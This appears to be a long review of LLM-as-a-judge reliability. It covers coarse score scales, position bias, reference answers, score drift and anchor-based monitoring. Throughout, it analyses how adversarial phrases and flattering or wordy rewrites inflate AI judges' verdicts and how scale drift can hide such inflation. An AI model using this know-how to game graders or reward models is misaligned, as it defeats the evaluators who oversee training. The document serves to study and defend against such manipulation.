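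Gondara and colleagues had three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-30B-A3B) use five judging formats to assess the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. The table gives the range across the three judges for four of these formats. The fifth format compared each response with one fixed rival.

| Format | Two random responses tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
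|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Comparison of every pair | 4–7% | 14–28 | 4–10% |

Each judge used between 33 and 37 of the 101 values on the 0-to-100 scale, mostly multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 65 and 45) made up 70% of DeepSeek's verdicts. A second formula, which gives more weight to rarely used scores, puts the effective number of values between 9 and 12. By either formula, the 0-to-100 scale offered only two or three times the resolution of the 1-to-5 scale, despite having twenty times as many values.

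Comparisons produced fewer ties than scores, but their top choices matched GPT-4's less often. Gondara and colleagues measured how often each format's top response was also a top response in GPT-4's ratings. For DeepSeek, the rate was 60.7% with scores from 0 to 100 and 54.4% with comparisons. For Nemotron, the rates were 53.7% and 37.8%, while random choice would have given 35.7%. The comparisons ran in only one order, so position bias, rather than quality, decided many of them. Nemotron chose the first-listed of four responses 67.5% of the time.

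The differences in ties did not clearly affect training results. Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's verdicts to select training data and fine-tuned 66 small models. Selected data often beat randomly chosen data, but no scoring format was reliably better than another. The experiment could detect differences of about three to five percentage points in win rate, so smaller differences may exist.

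### When a coarse scale hides a manipulation

A small rise can leave the printed score unchanged, as with Answer 2 in the mountain example, or raise it to the next step. Suppose, as a simplification, that a judge has an underlying score for each response and prints the nearest whole number. A manipulation that adds 0.2 might raise a response's underlying score from 3.4 to 3.6, and so its printed score from 3 to 4. If the underlying scores were spread evenly, one response in five would gain a full point, and the average printed score would still rise by 0.2. But compressed scores cluster. When they cluster around 3.8, almost no printed scores change, and the manipulation seems to have no effect.

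In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) raised the volume of recorded speech clips by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder clips the same average score as the originals on a scale of 1 to 5. In direct comparisons, however, the louder clips had a win rate of 59.1%, with ties counted as half and results averaged over both presentation orders. A test of the scores alone would have missed this effect of volume.

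Adding silence had a larger effect that barely showed in the scores, this time against the altered clip. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to each end of the clips, another judge, UniSRM, gave 86% of them the same score as before, and the average score changed by 0.01. In pairwise comparisons, the padded clip's preference rate fell to 6.9%.

Comparisons did not always reveal more than scores did. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored clips with added silence about half a point higher on a 10-point scale, but showed almost no preference for them in comparisons, partly because so many were ties. Its scores for louder clips varied too much to show a clear effect in either direction, because of noise rather than coarse scoring steps. These models were judging speech, so the effects may differ in size for text.

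Expected scores, computed from the judge's probabilities, can recover some of the detail lost in whole-number scores. Girrbach and colleagues compared them with printed scores from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random, on ten sets of paired responses. Expected scores raised average accuracy from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3-14B, so the probabilities are not reliable for every model. The tie rates that Gondara and colleagues found apply only to printed verdicts, and they note that expected scores would make even the 1-to-5 scale effectively continuous.

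The choice of readout could also have changed the 2024 results. A one-word phrase raised FlanT5-xl's average consistency score from 3.88 to 4.13 and improved the rank from 8.50 to 3.51. Rounded to whole numbers, both averages are 4, so an experiment that recorded only printed scores might have found many ties and little change in rank. The four-word phrase for overall quality raised the score by a full point, so its effect would probably have been visible with either readout.

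Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, found that a scale's width, step size and starting number also affected judges' scores and their robustness. Some of the largest shifts occurred on narrow scales and on scales that start from an unusual number. A result for one scale may not hold for another, even with the same judge.

A coarse scale can also look safer than it is because of how a test counts ties. Suppose a manipulation raises a losing response's score from 3 to 4, tying it with its rival. A flip rate that counts only outright wins would not include this case. But if the pipeline breaks ties at random, the response now wins half the time, when before it would never have been chosen. A test of manipulation therefore has to break ties the same way the pipeline does, or report them separately.

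## What a second response changes for an attacker

A second response doesn't by itself remove the effect of an attacker's phrase, though the lack of one is a plausible explanation for the 2024 result. A judge that sees a single response has nothing to compare it with, so a phrase could raise the score unchecked. A simple model of a score shows what a comparison does remove.

### What subtraction removes

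Suppose a judge's score for a response is the sum of four parts:

score = shared offset + quality + manipulation effect + noise

The shared offset is the judge's general generosity on a prompt, which shifts the scores of all responses equally. The noise is random variation between runs. In the mountain example, the two answers had expected scores of 4.2 and 3.7. With an offset of 3 and no noise, their qualities are 1.2 and 0.7. A phrase that adds 1 point to Answer 2 raises its score to 4.7, half a point above the better answer's score.

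Subtracting one score from the other gives

score 2 − score 1 = (quality 2 − quality 1) + (effect 2 − effect 1) + (noise 2 − noise 1)

The offset cancels because it shifts both scores equally. If the judge were half a point stricter on this question, Answer 1 would score 3.7 and Answer 2 would score 4.2, so Answer 2 would still lead by half a point. The phrase's effect would cancel only if both answers contained the phrase and gained equally from it, but only Answer 2 contains it. If a judge compared responses by computing a hidden score for each and choosing the higher, the phrase would therefore work as well on that judge as on one that outputs its scores.

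In the 2024 experiment, Raina and colleagues ranked each summary against other summaries of the same passage, scored by the same judge with the same prompt. The offset, meaning the judge's general tendency to give high scores, therefore could not affect a summary's rank, and it can't explain the gap in ranks between the two formats. It matters when an evaluator compares scores from different prompts or dates, or holds them to a fixed pass mark.

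The missing reference point can explain that gap only if the phrase has less effect when the judge also sees a competing response. The near-even win probabilities are consistent with this, but they would also result if the search found weaker phrases for comparisons than for scores.

### One word in both formats

Giving the pairwise judge the phrases fitted to absolute scoring would directly separate these possibilities. If those phrases win comparisons, the search for pairwise phrases missed ones that work, and if they don't, something about the pairwise set-up weakens them.

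Raina and colleagues do not report this test, but their appendix contains a small version of it by accident. For overall quality on TopicalChat, the search chose the same first word in both formats. The one-word results therefore show the same manipulation on the same judge:

| Format | Before | After | Rank out of 6 | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 2.93 | 3.61 | 1.54 | 89% |
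| Pairwise comparison | 50.00% | 50.93% | 3.37 | 53% |

These results rule out the possibility that FlanT5-xl simply compared replies by their hidden absolute scores. The word added 0.68 points, while the average scores of the six systems that wrote the replies differed by only 0.32 before manipulation. If the judge had compared those scores, the reply with the added word would have ranked about as high in both formats. General indecision can't explain the difference either. If all the judge's verdicts were close to 50%, the gaps between honest replies would shrink too, and the manipulated reply would still rank above them, but it gained only about an eighth of a place.

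The search method adds a little to this evidence, because it builds a phrase one word at a time and tries every word on a long list at each step. On both TopicalChat and SummEval, the pairwise search therefore tried every one-word phrase that the absolute-scoring search could have chosen. On TopicalChat it also tried the two-word phrase that brought the absolute-scoring rank to 1.22, since that phrase begins with the shared word. It kept a different second word, so the absolute-scoring phrase cannot have done better in pairwise comparison on the replies used for fitting. In the final test, the phrase it kept had a win probability of 53.34% and a rank of 3.18.

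A poor search therefore probably doesn't explain the gap for the shortest phrases. The fitting set was small (two replies to each of 12 dialogues), so a rejected word might have done somewhat better on other replies, but it would have had to do far better to close the gap. A poor search might still explain the gap for phrases of three or four words, because the two searches had taken different paths by then, and a search that adds one word at a time can miss words that work only in combination.

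No later study appears to have run the full test. Li and colleagues used instructions worded separately for each format. Tripathi and colleagues used the same text in both formats, but they changed its style rather than adding a phrase, and pairwise judgments were easier to sway than absolute scores. Showing the judge a second response evidently doesn't weaken every kind of manipulation.

Even the shared word doesn't isolate the effect of the rival response, because the two formats also used different prompts and forms of answer. A cleaner experiment would show the judge both responses and ask it to score just one, using the absolute-scoring prompt. If the phrase then added less to the score than it does without a rival, the visible rival would be the likely cause of the difference between formats; otherwise, the cause would more likely be the question or the form of the answer.

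### Whether the phrase must suit every rival

Raina and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation for the difference. In absolute scoring, an attacker can look for unusual text that the model handles poorly and that happens to get a high score. In pairwise comparison, the judge also considers an ordinary second response, so a universal phrase has to work regardless of what that response contains.

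In the additive model, this requirement doesn't make the attack harder, because a phrase that adds a fixed amount helps equally against every rival. It makes the attack harder only if the phrase's effect depends on the rival, for example if it helps against a short summary but hurts against a long one.

The appendix allows a partial check. Raina and colleagues fitted each phrase to responses from only two of the systems in the collection, and in the test results they report win probabilities separately for contests between those two systems and contests between other systems. With four-word phrases, and a starting point of 50% in every case, the results were:

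| Quality judged | Both responses from fitted systems | Both from other systems |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 50.01% | 51.27% |
| SummEval, consistency | 56.64% | 56.85% |
| TopicalChat, overall | 55.18% | 53.33% |
| TopicalChat, continuity | 54.88% | 53.45% |

The variety of rivals does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the phrases did not do much better in the contests they were fitted to than in other contests. They did better by less than two percentage points on TopicalChat and slightly worse on SummEval. The phrase for overall summary quality gained almost nothing even between the two systems that the search used.

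This is evidence against the explanation but does not disprove it. The passages were new, so the rival texts were new too, even when they came from a familiar system. A stricter test would fit a phrase against one fixed rival text. This matters in practice because some pipelines compare every response with the same rival, and an attacker who knew that rival would only need a phrase that works against it.

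### Whether the two orders demand opposite outputs

Raina and colleagues also offer an explanation based on presentation order. In absolute scoring, the phrase always has to push the judge towards the same output, the top score. In pairwise comparison, the judge answers A or B, and the evaluator runs the comparison in both orders. The same phrase therefore has to make A more likely when the manipulated summary comes first and less likely when it comes second.

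Running the comparison in both orders and averaging the results blocks phrases that push the judge toward a label, but not phrases that make the attacker's summary look better. Suppose a phrase raises the probability that the judge picks A by ten points wherever it appears in the prompt. The attacker's summary gains ten points when it is labeled A and loses ten when it is labeled B, so averaging cancels the advantage. A phrase that makes its own summary look better raises the probability of A in one order and of B in the other, so the advantage remains after averaging.

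Raina and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the conflict. They fitted some new phrases with the manipulated summary always first and others with it always second, then tested each phrase in the position it was fitted for. The table compares these results with those for the best phrase fitted to both orders. All the figures are for overall summary quality on FlanT5-xl, and the log-odds column makes gains from different starting points comparable.

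| Position of the manipulated summary | Words in phrase | Win probability, before and after | Gain in log-odds | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, averaged | 3 | 50.00% → 54.48% | 0.18 | 6.97 |
| Always first | 1 | 41.54% → 50.03% | 0.34 | 6.17 |
| Always second | 4 | 58.46% → 62.64% | 0.18 | 7.06 |

The starting probabilities differ because FlanT5-xl tended to favour the second summary. When the manipulated summary was always first, a single word shifted the log-odds nearly twice as much as the best phrase for both orders, and it improved the rank by a further 0.80 places. When the manipulated summary was always second, removing the conflict did not help.

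The conflict between orders therefore explains little of the gap between formats. The four-word phrase for absolute scoring reached a rank of 1.03, almost six places better than the 6.97 reached under comparison. With the summary fixed in first position, a single-word phrase closed about an eighth of that gap, and a three-word phrase did worse, at 6.81. Raina and colleagues similarly write that comparison was only slightly less robust without the conflict, if at all, and that some other aspect of comparison probably contributes more to its robustness.

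In their 2026 review, Al Masoud and colleagues state as a finding that comparison creates competing objectives, which a single phrase inherently struggles to satisfy. They describe the experiment but do not mention the test that undercut this explanation.

### Whether the judge was simply better at comparing

Accuracy can't explain why scoring was easier to manipulate than comparison on TopicalChat, where the two formats were almost equally accurate for overall quality. It might explain the difference on summaries, because FlanT5-xl was far more accurate at comparing them than at scoring them, and a judge that assesses text well might be hard to manipulate in any format.

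Continuity looks like an even better control because its correlations were nearly equal, at 43.5 for comparisons and 43.2 for scores. Raina and colleagues chose it partly for that similarity. The four-word pairwise phrase raised the win probability to only 54.06%, for a rank of 3.12. The published rank for absolute scoring is 1.86, but it comes from the table that is probably a copy of GPT-3.5's results, so the overall figures are safer evidence.

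More accurate judges were also not always more resistant to attack. Mistral-7B's absolute scores for overall summary quality had a correlation of only 10.2 with human ratings, but the phrase transferred from FlanT5-xl made summaries rank lower. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate judge of continuity, with a correlation of 57.7, and the continuity phrase still moved replies well up its ranking. Because these phrases were transferred, Mistral-7B may have resisted only because the phrase exploited a weakness in FlanT5-xl that Mistral-7B didn't share.

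Comparing two responses also isn't always more accurate than scoring them separately. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on five collections of paired responses with human preferences. With basic prompts, the models chose the better response in 72.3% of cases when they compared the pair directly and in 67.8% when they scored each response from 1 to 5. But on one of the collections, LLMBar-Adversarial, scoring was more accurate, at 65.0% against 61.7% for comparison. In each of its 319 pairs, the worse response departs from the instruction but has some superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or better formatting. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reported a similar result on the same pairs, with 46.1% for scoring and 42.3% for comparison.

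In these tests, pairwise comparison was no more accurate than absolute scoring on the pairs that most resemble manipulation by style. Its resistance to FlanT5-xl's phrases is therefore unlikely to come from a general ability to disregard superficial features.

### Reference answers

An evaluator can give an absolute-scoring judge a reference point without adding a competitor, for example by showing the judge a good answer to the same prompt and asking it to score the response with that answer in mind.

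Shi and colleagues tested this with reference answers, most of them written by GPT-4o. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response in a pair counted as the judge's choice. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which that choice matched the human preference.

| Collection | 11 open models, no reference | With reference | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, no reference | With reference |
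|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 77.8 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 65.0 | 71.7 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| MTBench | 68.4 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| InstruSum | 60.8 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| HREF | 67.2 | 73.1 | 79.9 | 83.9 |
| Average | 67.8 | 73.6 | 80.0 | 81.7 |

References helped the open models on every collection. The two stronger models gained less on average and lost a point on LLMBar-Natural, perhaps because they could already work out much of what the reference supplied.

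A reference also helps more when the prompt tells the judge how to use it. In Shi and colleagues' pairwise tests, an older prompt that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it raised the open models' accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0%. A prompt that told the judge to check facts and quality against the reference raised it to 79.1%. The quality of the reference mattered too, at least for a strong judge. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 83.2% to 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, but only to 83.4% with references from a much weaker model.

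These accuracy gains don't show that a reference makes a judge harder to manipulate. The closest evidence is from LLMBar-Adversarial, where the open models gained 6.7 points. But they gained almost as much (6.6 points) on InstruSum, a collection of summaries not designed to mislead a judge. The improvement on misleading responses may therefore reflect better judgment in general, rather than any special resistance to surface appeal.

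In the additive model, a reference leaves the manipulation effect in place, because the response contains the added phrase and the reference does not. The effect would shrink only if the reference changed how the judge read the phrase. This could happen with Shi and colleagues' comparison prompt, which tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. A judge that followed this instruction would count an added phrase as a fault, but they did not test added phrases. There is some reason to doubt that a reference would help. Al Masoud and colleagues report that in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges that verify answers for training accepted responses with almost no content in up to 80 to 90% of cases, although this task normally supplies a correct solution to check against.

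To test resistance, researchers would score the same responses with and without the phrase, both when the judge sees the reference and when it doesn't. They would then measure how much the reference changes the phrase's effect. Accuracy on unaltered responses could rise whether that effect shrinks, stays the same or even grows.

### Scored examples

A scored example gives the judge a response to another prompt, along with its score. It shows how strictly to mark, but not what a good answer to the current question looks like.

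Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether giving a judge a scored example improves its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge must pick the best of four responses. Their main judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and they counted a tie for first place as an error. The judge was right 71.7% of the time (±2.1 points) without an example, 72.4% with an example of a good response, and 73.8% with an example of a bad one. An example of a good response from a different category of task also gave 72.4%, which suggests that the example helped the judge use the scale but taught it little about the task.

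The additive model helps explain why the gain is so small. Lail and Markham used the same example for all four responses to a prompt, so if it made the judge stricter, it lowered all four scores without changing their order. An example can change the winner only if it has some other effect, such as making the scores less noisy or moving them away from a part of the scale where scores cluster.

Averaging improved accuracy much more. When Lail and Markham took the mean of eight scores for each response, accuracy rose to 81.5% and ties for first place fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Adding the example of a bad response then raised accuracy only to 81.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

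Neither method was tried on manipulated responses. Averaging can even help an attacker, because it reduces noise without reducing the effect of a phrase that raises every score by the same amount. Suppose two responses are equal in quality, a phrase adds 0.3 points to one of them, and the noise in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The manipulated response wins 66% of the time when each response is scored once, and 88% of the time when each gets the average of eight scores.

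The result reverses when the quality gap is larger than the phrase's effect. If the manipulated response is half a point worse in quality, averaging cuts its share of wins from 39% to 21%. Averaging reduces noise, so the verdict depends more on the sum of quality and manipulation. A response with a weak phrase therefore wins less often if it is clearly worse, but more often if the two responses are close in quality.

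## How drifting score scales make inflation harder to see

Calibration drift is a change in what a given score means. A response that earned 3.5 last month may earn 3.9 today, even though nobody has edited it. Someone watching a judge's average scores can't tell a more lenient judge from a set of inflated responses.

When the judge and scoring prompt aren't held fixed, average scores can move because a new judge or a reworded prompt shifts the scale, or because the responses change while the scale stays the same. Drift can't explain why phrases worked so well on FlanT5-xl in 2024, because that experiment used the same judge and prompt throughout.

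### The wording of the scoring prompt

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed in their own work that adding one example of a 4-point response to a judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they then made small changes to a scoring prompt for five judges and kept the responses the same.

The original prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5. The table shows the effect of listing the same descriptions from 5 to 1, on 2,780 responses from the BiGGen Bench benchmark.

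| Judge | Scores that changed | Average size of change (points) | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 0.29 | 0.567 → 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 0.29 | 0.534 → 0.538 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 0.33 | 0.542 → 0.557 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 0.34 | 0.507 → 0.538 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 0.53 | 0.509 → 0.522 |

Between a quarter and almost half of the scores changed, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores rose slightly. An evaluator who checked only the correlation would have had no reason to suspect that the old and new scores were not interchangeable. The average size of change counts rises and falls alike, but some of them would cancel in an overall mean.

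Other small edits had similar effects. Replacing the numerals 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals changed between 17% and 33% of scores on the same benchmark. Adding a reference answer labelled 5 changed between 35% and 46%. These changes were often improvements, since references labelled 5 gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. References labelled 1 to 4 tended to move the scores given by DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models towards the label.

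### A new version of the judge

The most detailed evidence on judge versions comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit of essay scoring. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Twelve judges from four providers each scored the same 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

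On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores were far apart. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a difference of 219 points. Correlation doesn't measure such a difference, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. On the English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

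The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, so they are an imperfect standard for how strict a judge should be. The 219-point difference compares the judges with one another, so it doesn't depend on those scores, but it may depend on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.89). Rewording the English instructions changed the order much more (0.56).

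The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. Weighted kappa, in the last column, measures agreement with human scores and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
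| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

The largest shift, 133 points, is 13% of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same share would be about half a point, roughly what the longest consistency phrase added to FlanT5-xl's scores. An upgrade that shifted scores by that much could therefore hide a successful manipulation or make honest responses look manipulated.

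Kappa, which measures the judges' agreement with humans, changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would shift the scores without affecting it. A change in kappa can therefore be a sign of a new scale, but it doesn't show which way the scores moved or by how much. The judges ran on a hosted service, so the shifts may partly reflect changes in how the provider ran the models.

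### A change in the responses

If responses improve, average scores should rise without any drift. But a judge's error can also vary with the kind of response, so a new mix of responses can change the average gap between judge and human scores even if the judge stays the same.

In the essay audit, every judge was harsher towards strong essays than towards weak ones, relative to a human rater, on two of the four sets of English essays. If students in such a set improved, the judge's average would rise by less than the human average. The third set didn't show this pattern, and most judges showed the reverse on the fourth, so an evaluator can't assume that one correction will work for all material.

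Fine-tuned judges can also become less accurate as the responses change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that almost all judges trained on responses from stronger models lost accuracy on responses from weaker ones. On a set of mathematics problems, judges trained on weaker models' responses lost even more accuracy when assessing stronger ones. An AI feedback pipeline tends to create this harder case, because the model in training is supposed to improve.

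### How anchors separate the judge from the responses

An anchor set is a fixed collection of responses that people have already graded. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses one to find out whether a change in average scores comes from the judge or from the system it monitors. The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, people grade the anchors. The anchors and their grades then stay fixed.
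2. The judge scores every anchor, and the evaluator records the average gap between its scores and the human grades.
3. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five new responses.
4. If the gap moves persistently away from its starting value, the anchor alarm sounds.
5. If an alarm for the new responses sounds as well, the evaluator blames the judge, provided that the anchor alarm came first or followed within a set number of responses. Otherwise the evaluator blames the system.

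The anchors and their grades stay the same when the system being judged gets better or worse, so a persistent change in the gap must come from the judge's model or prompt. The waiting period in the last step is necessary because a changed judge also shifts the scores of new responses, and the alarm for those scores may go off first.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 real responses, with a change after the first 300. In one test, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. In another test, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt. The method correctly attributed the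 score change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in every run on summaries.

Larger shifts can be detected with fewer anchors. In the essay audit, re-scoring 20 essays under both versions would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays.

### An average that rises by 0.4

Suppose a judge scores a chatbot's responses from 1 to 5, and the average rises from 3.6 to 4.0 in a month. The evaluator also has a set of anchors that humans graded 3.2 on average. At the start of the month, the judge gave these anchors an average of 3.5, which was 0.3 above the human average.

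If the judge now gives the anchors an average of 3.9, the gap has grown to 0.7. The anchors rose by the same 0.4 as the new responses, so a more lenient judge accounts for the whole rise. If the anchors still average 3.5, the judge's scale hasn't moved and the new responses caused the rise. They may be better, or they may contain something that inflates their scores. Rescoring the anchors can't show which, because the anchors contain neither the improvement nor the manipulation, so people would have to grade some of the new responses.

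The same subtraction handles mixed cases:

rise due to the responses = rise in new responses' average − rise in anchors' average

| Rise in new responses | Rise in anchors | Rise due to the responses | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | The judge became more lenient |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Improvement or manipulation |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | A slightly more lenient judge, plus improvement or manipulation |
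| 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | A stricter judge conceals improvement or manipulation |

In the last case the average doesn't move, so an evaluator without anchors would see nothing to investigate. A monitor also has to look for both rises and falls. Li's method raises an alarm about new responses only when quality seems to drop, so inflated responses would not trigger it.

The subtraction assumes that the judge's scale moves equally for the anchors and the new responses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found a case where it didn't. They had older and newer versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on a wider pool of proposals, where the difference was too small to be clear. Anchors that don't resemble the new responses can therefore give the wrong correction.

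Ordinary anchors can also miss a change in how easily irrelevant text sways the judge. Zhang and Yang gave judges sound proposals along with a list of defects that belonged to a different proposal. The list lowered Qwen 3.5's scores by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6's by only 0.30. The update had made the model less susceptible to this distraction, but another update could make a judge more susceptible to some phrase. The scores of anchors without that phrase might not change, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the judge was the same as before.

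Adjusting the judge's scores to match human grades doesn't undo a manipulation either. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 ways of doing this with a small set of human-graded responses. Fourteen significantly reduced the average error, but the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after. Many of these methods never reverse the order of two responses, so if a phrase has lifted a poor response above a good one, they can at best produce a tie.

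### What a comparison cancels

In the additive model, comparing two responses cancels any shift common to both scores, so drift that moves every score equally does not affect the result. This does not protect comparisons from manipulation, because a phrase in only one response still changes the difference between the scores.

A new version of a judge can shift some scores more than others. On the research proposals, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on average, but it also ranked the proposals differently. Of the proposals in the top 30% under the old version, 37% dropped out under the new one, about 12 percentage points more than when the same version scored everything twice. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the old top group dropped out. Zhang and Yang derived these rankings from absolute scores, so the results don't show how direct comparisons would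 have changed, but they do show that an update can alter the differences between responses' scores and that subtraction can't remove this change.

Direct comparisons also change with the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight models as judges on the 419 pairs in LLMBar. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%, which means many verdicts must have changed even though the responses were the same. Swapping the order of the responses reversed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. If the judge changes, a change in win rate is therefore as ambiguous as a change in average score.

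Win rates are relative, so they can also miss changes that affect all responses equally. If both mountain answers lost the same amount of substance, Answer 1 could still beat Answer 2 with probability 0.625. Across a full set of rivals, the average win probability is always 50%, whether the responses are all excellent or all poor. If every response added the same inflating phrase and gained equally from it, absolute scores would rise and give the evaluator something to investigate, but win rates would not change.

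An evaluator can detect a rise or fall shared by all new responses by comparing them with a fixed set of old ones. But the old responses lack whatever the new ones have gained, so a rising win rate could still mean either improvement or manipulation.

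## When pairwise comparison is easier to manipulate

Tripathi and colleagues found in 2025 that rewriting a losing answer in a more confident, wordier or more flattering style reversed LLM judges' preferences in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only about 9% of the time under absolute scoring. In 2024, Raina and colleagues had found that adding short phrases worked far better against absolute scoring than against pairwise comparison. The two experiments used different manipulations, judges and prompts, so both results can be correct.

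### Restyling the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues took their answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Six chatbots of very different strength, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, had answered each question. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the answer the judge had rejected in one of the three styles. The researchers told it not to change any facts or figures, even to correct a mistake. One chatbot had wrongly answered that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now first, and o3-mini's assertive version repeated the claim with complete certainty.

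The table shows the percentage of cases in which the restyled answer overtook its rival.

| Judge | Assertive, absolute | Assertive, pairwise | Wordy, absolute | Wordy, pairwise | Flattering, absolute | Flattering, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.0 | 42.5 | 12.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.0 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
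| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 36.0 |

For every judge and every style, the flip rate was at least three times as high under pairwise comparison as under absolute scoring. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. Llama-3.3-70B reversed more of its comparisons than the small Llama did when the answer became assertive or wordy. Qwen2.5-72B resisted assertive answers better than the small Qwen, but did about as badly on the other two styles.

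A reversal here could be correct. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and o3-mini is much newer than the models that wrote the answers, so some of its rewrites may have been clearer as well as more confident. Tripathi and colleagues report no control in which o3-mini rewrote the losing answer in a neutral style. The gap between the two formats is informative because both received the same rewritten text, but part of it could reflect judges detecting real improvements better when they compare answers.

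### When a tie is the right verdict

A second test removed most of this doubt by using answers that software could check for quality. Tripathi and colleagues adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following. Each prompt asked a question and set three formatting rules, such as a number of paragraphs or the use of bullet points. GPT-4 wrote an answer that obeyed all three rules, then restyled it without breaking any. The judges were told to assess only how well each answer followed the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judging prompts for the two formats were also worded almost identically, unlike those in the 2024 experiment.

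Under absolute scoring, the plain and restyled answers tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases, depending on the judge. Under pairwise comparison, the judges called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties, and they chose the restyled answer more often than the plain one.

The high tie rate for absolute scores is puzzling because Tripathi and colleagues say they used expected scores, which are almost never exactly equal. The paper describes the scores both as whole numbers from 1 to 7 and as probability-weighted averages. It defines a tie as identical scores and doesn't mention rounding. Rounding the expected scores, or using the judges' printed scores instead, would explain the ties. Ties could also occur without either if the judges were so certain of the top score that both averages matched to the last recorded decimal.

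If the scores were rounded, the ties show only that the effect of style was usually too small to change the rounded score, since a coarse scale hides small effects. The pairwise verdicts may have preserved much finer differences. Suppose a judge strongly favours whichever answer comes first and gives these probabilities:

| Order | Assertive answer wins | Plain answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
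| Assertive answer first | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Plain answer first | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.455 | 0.05 |

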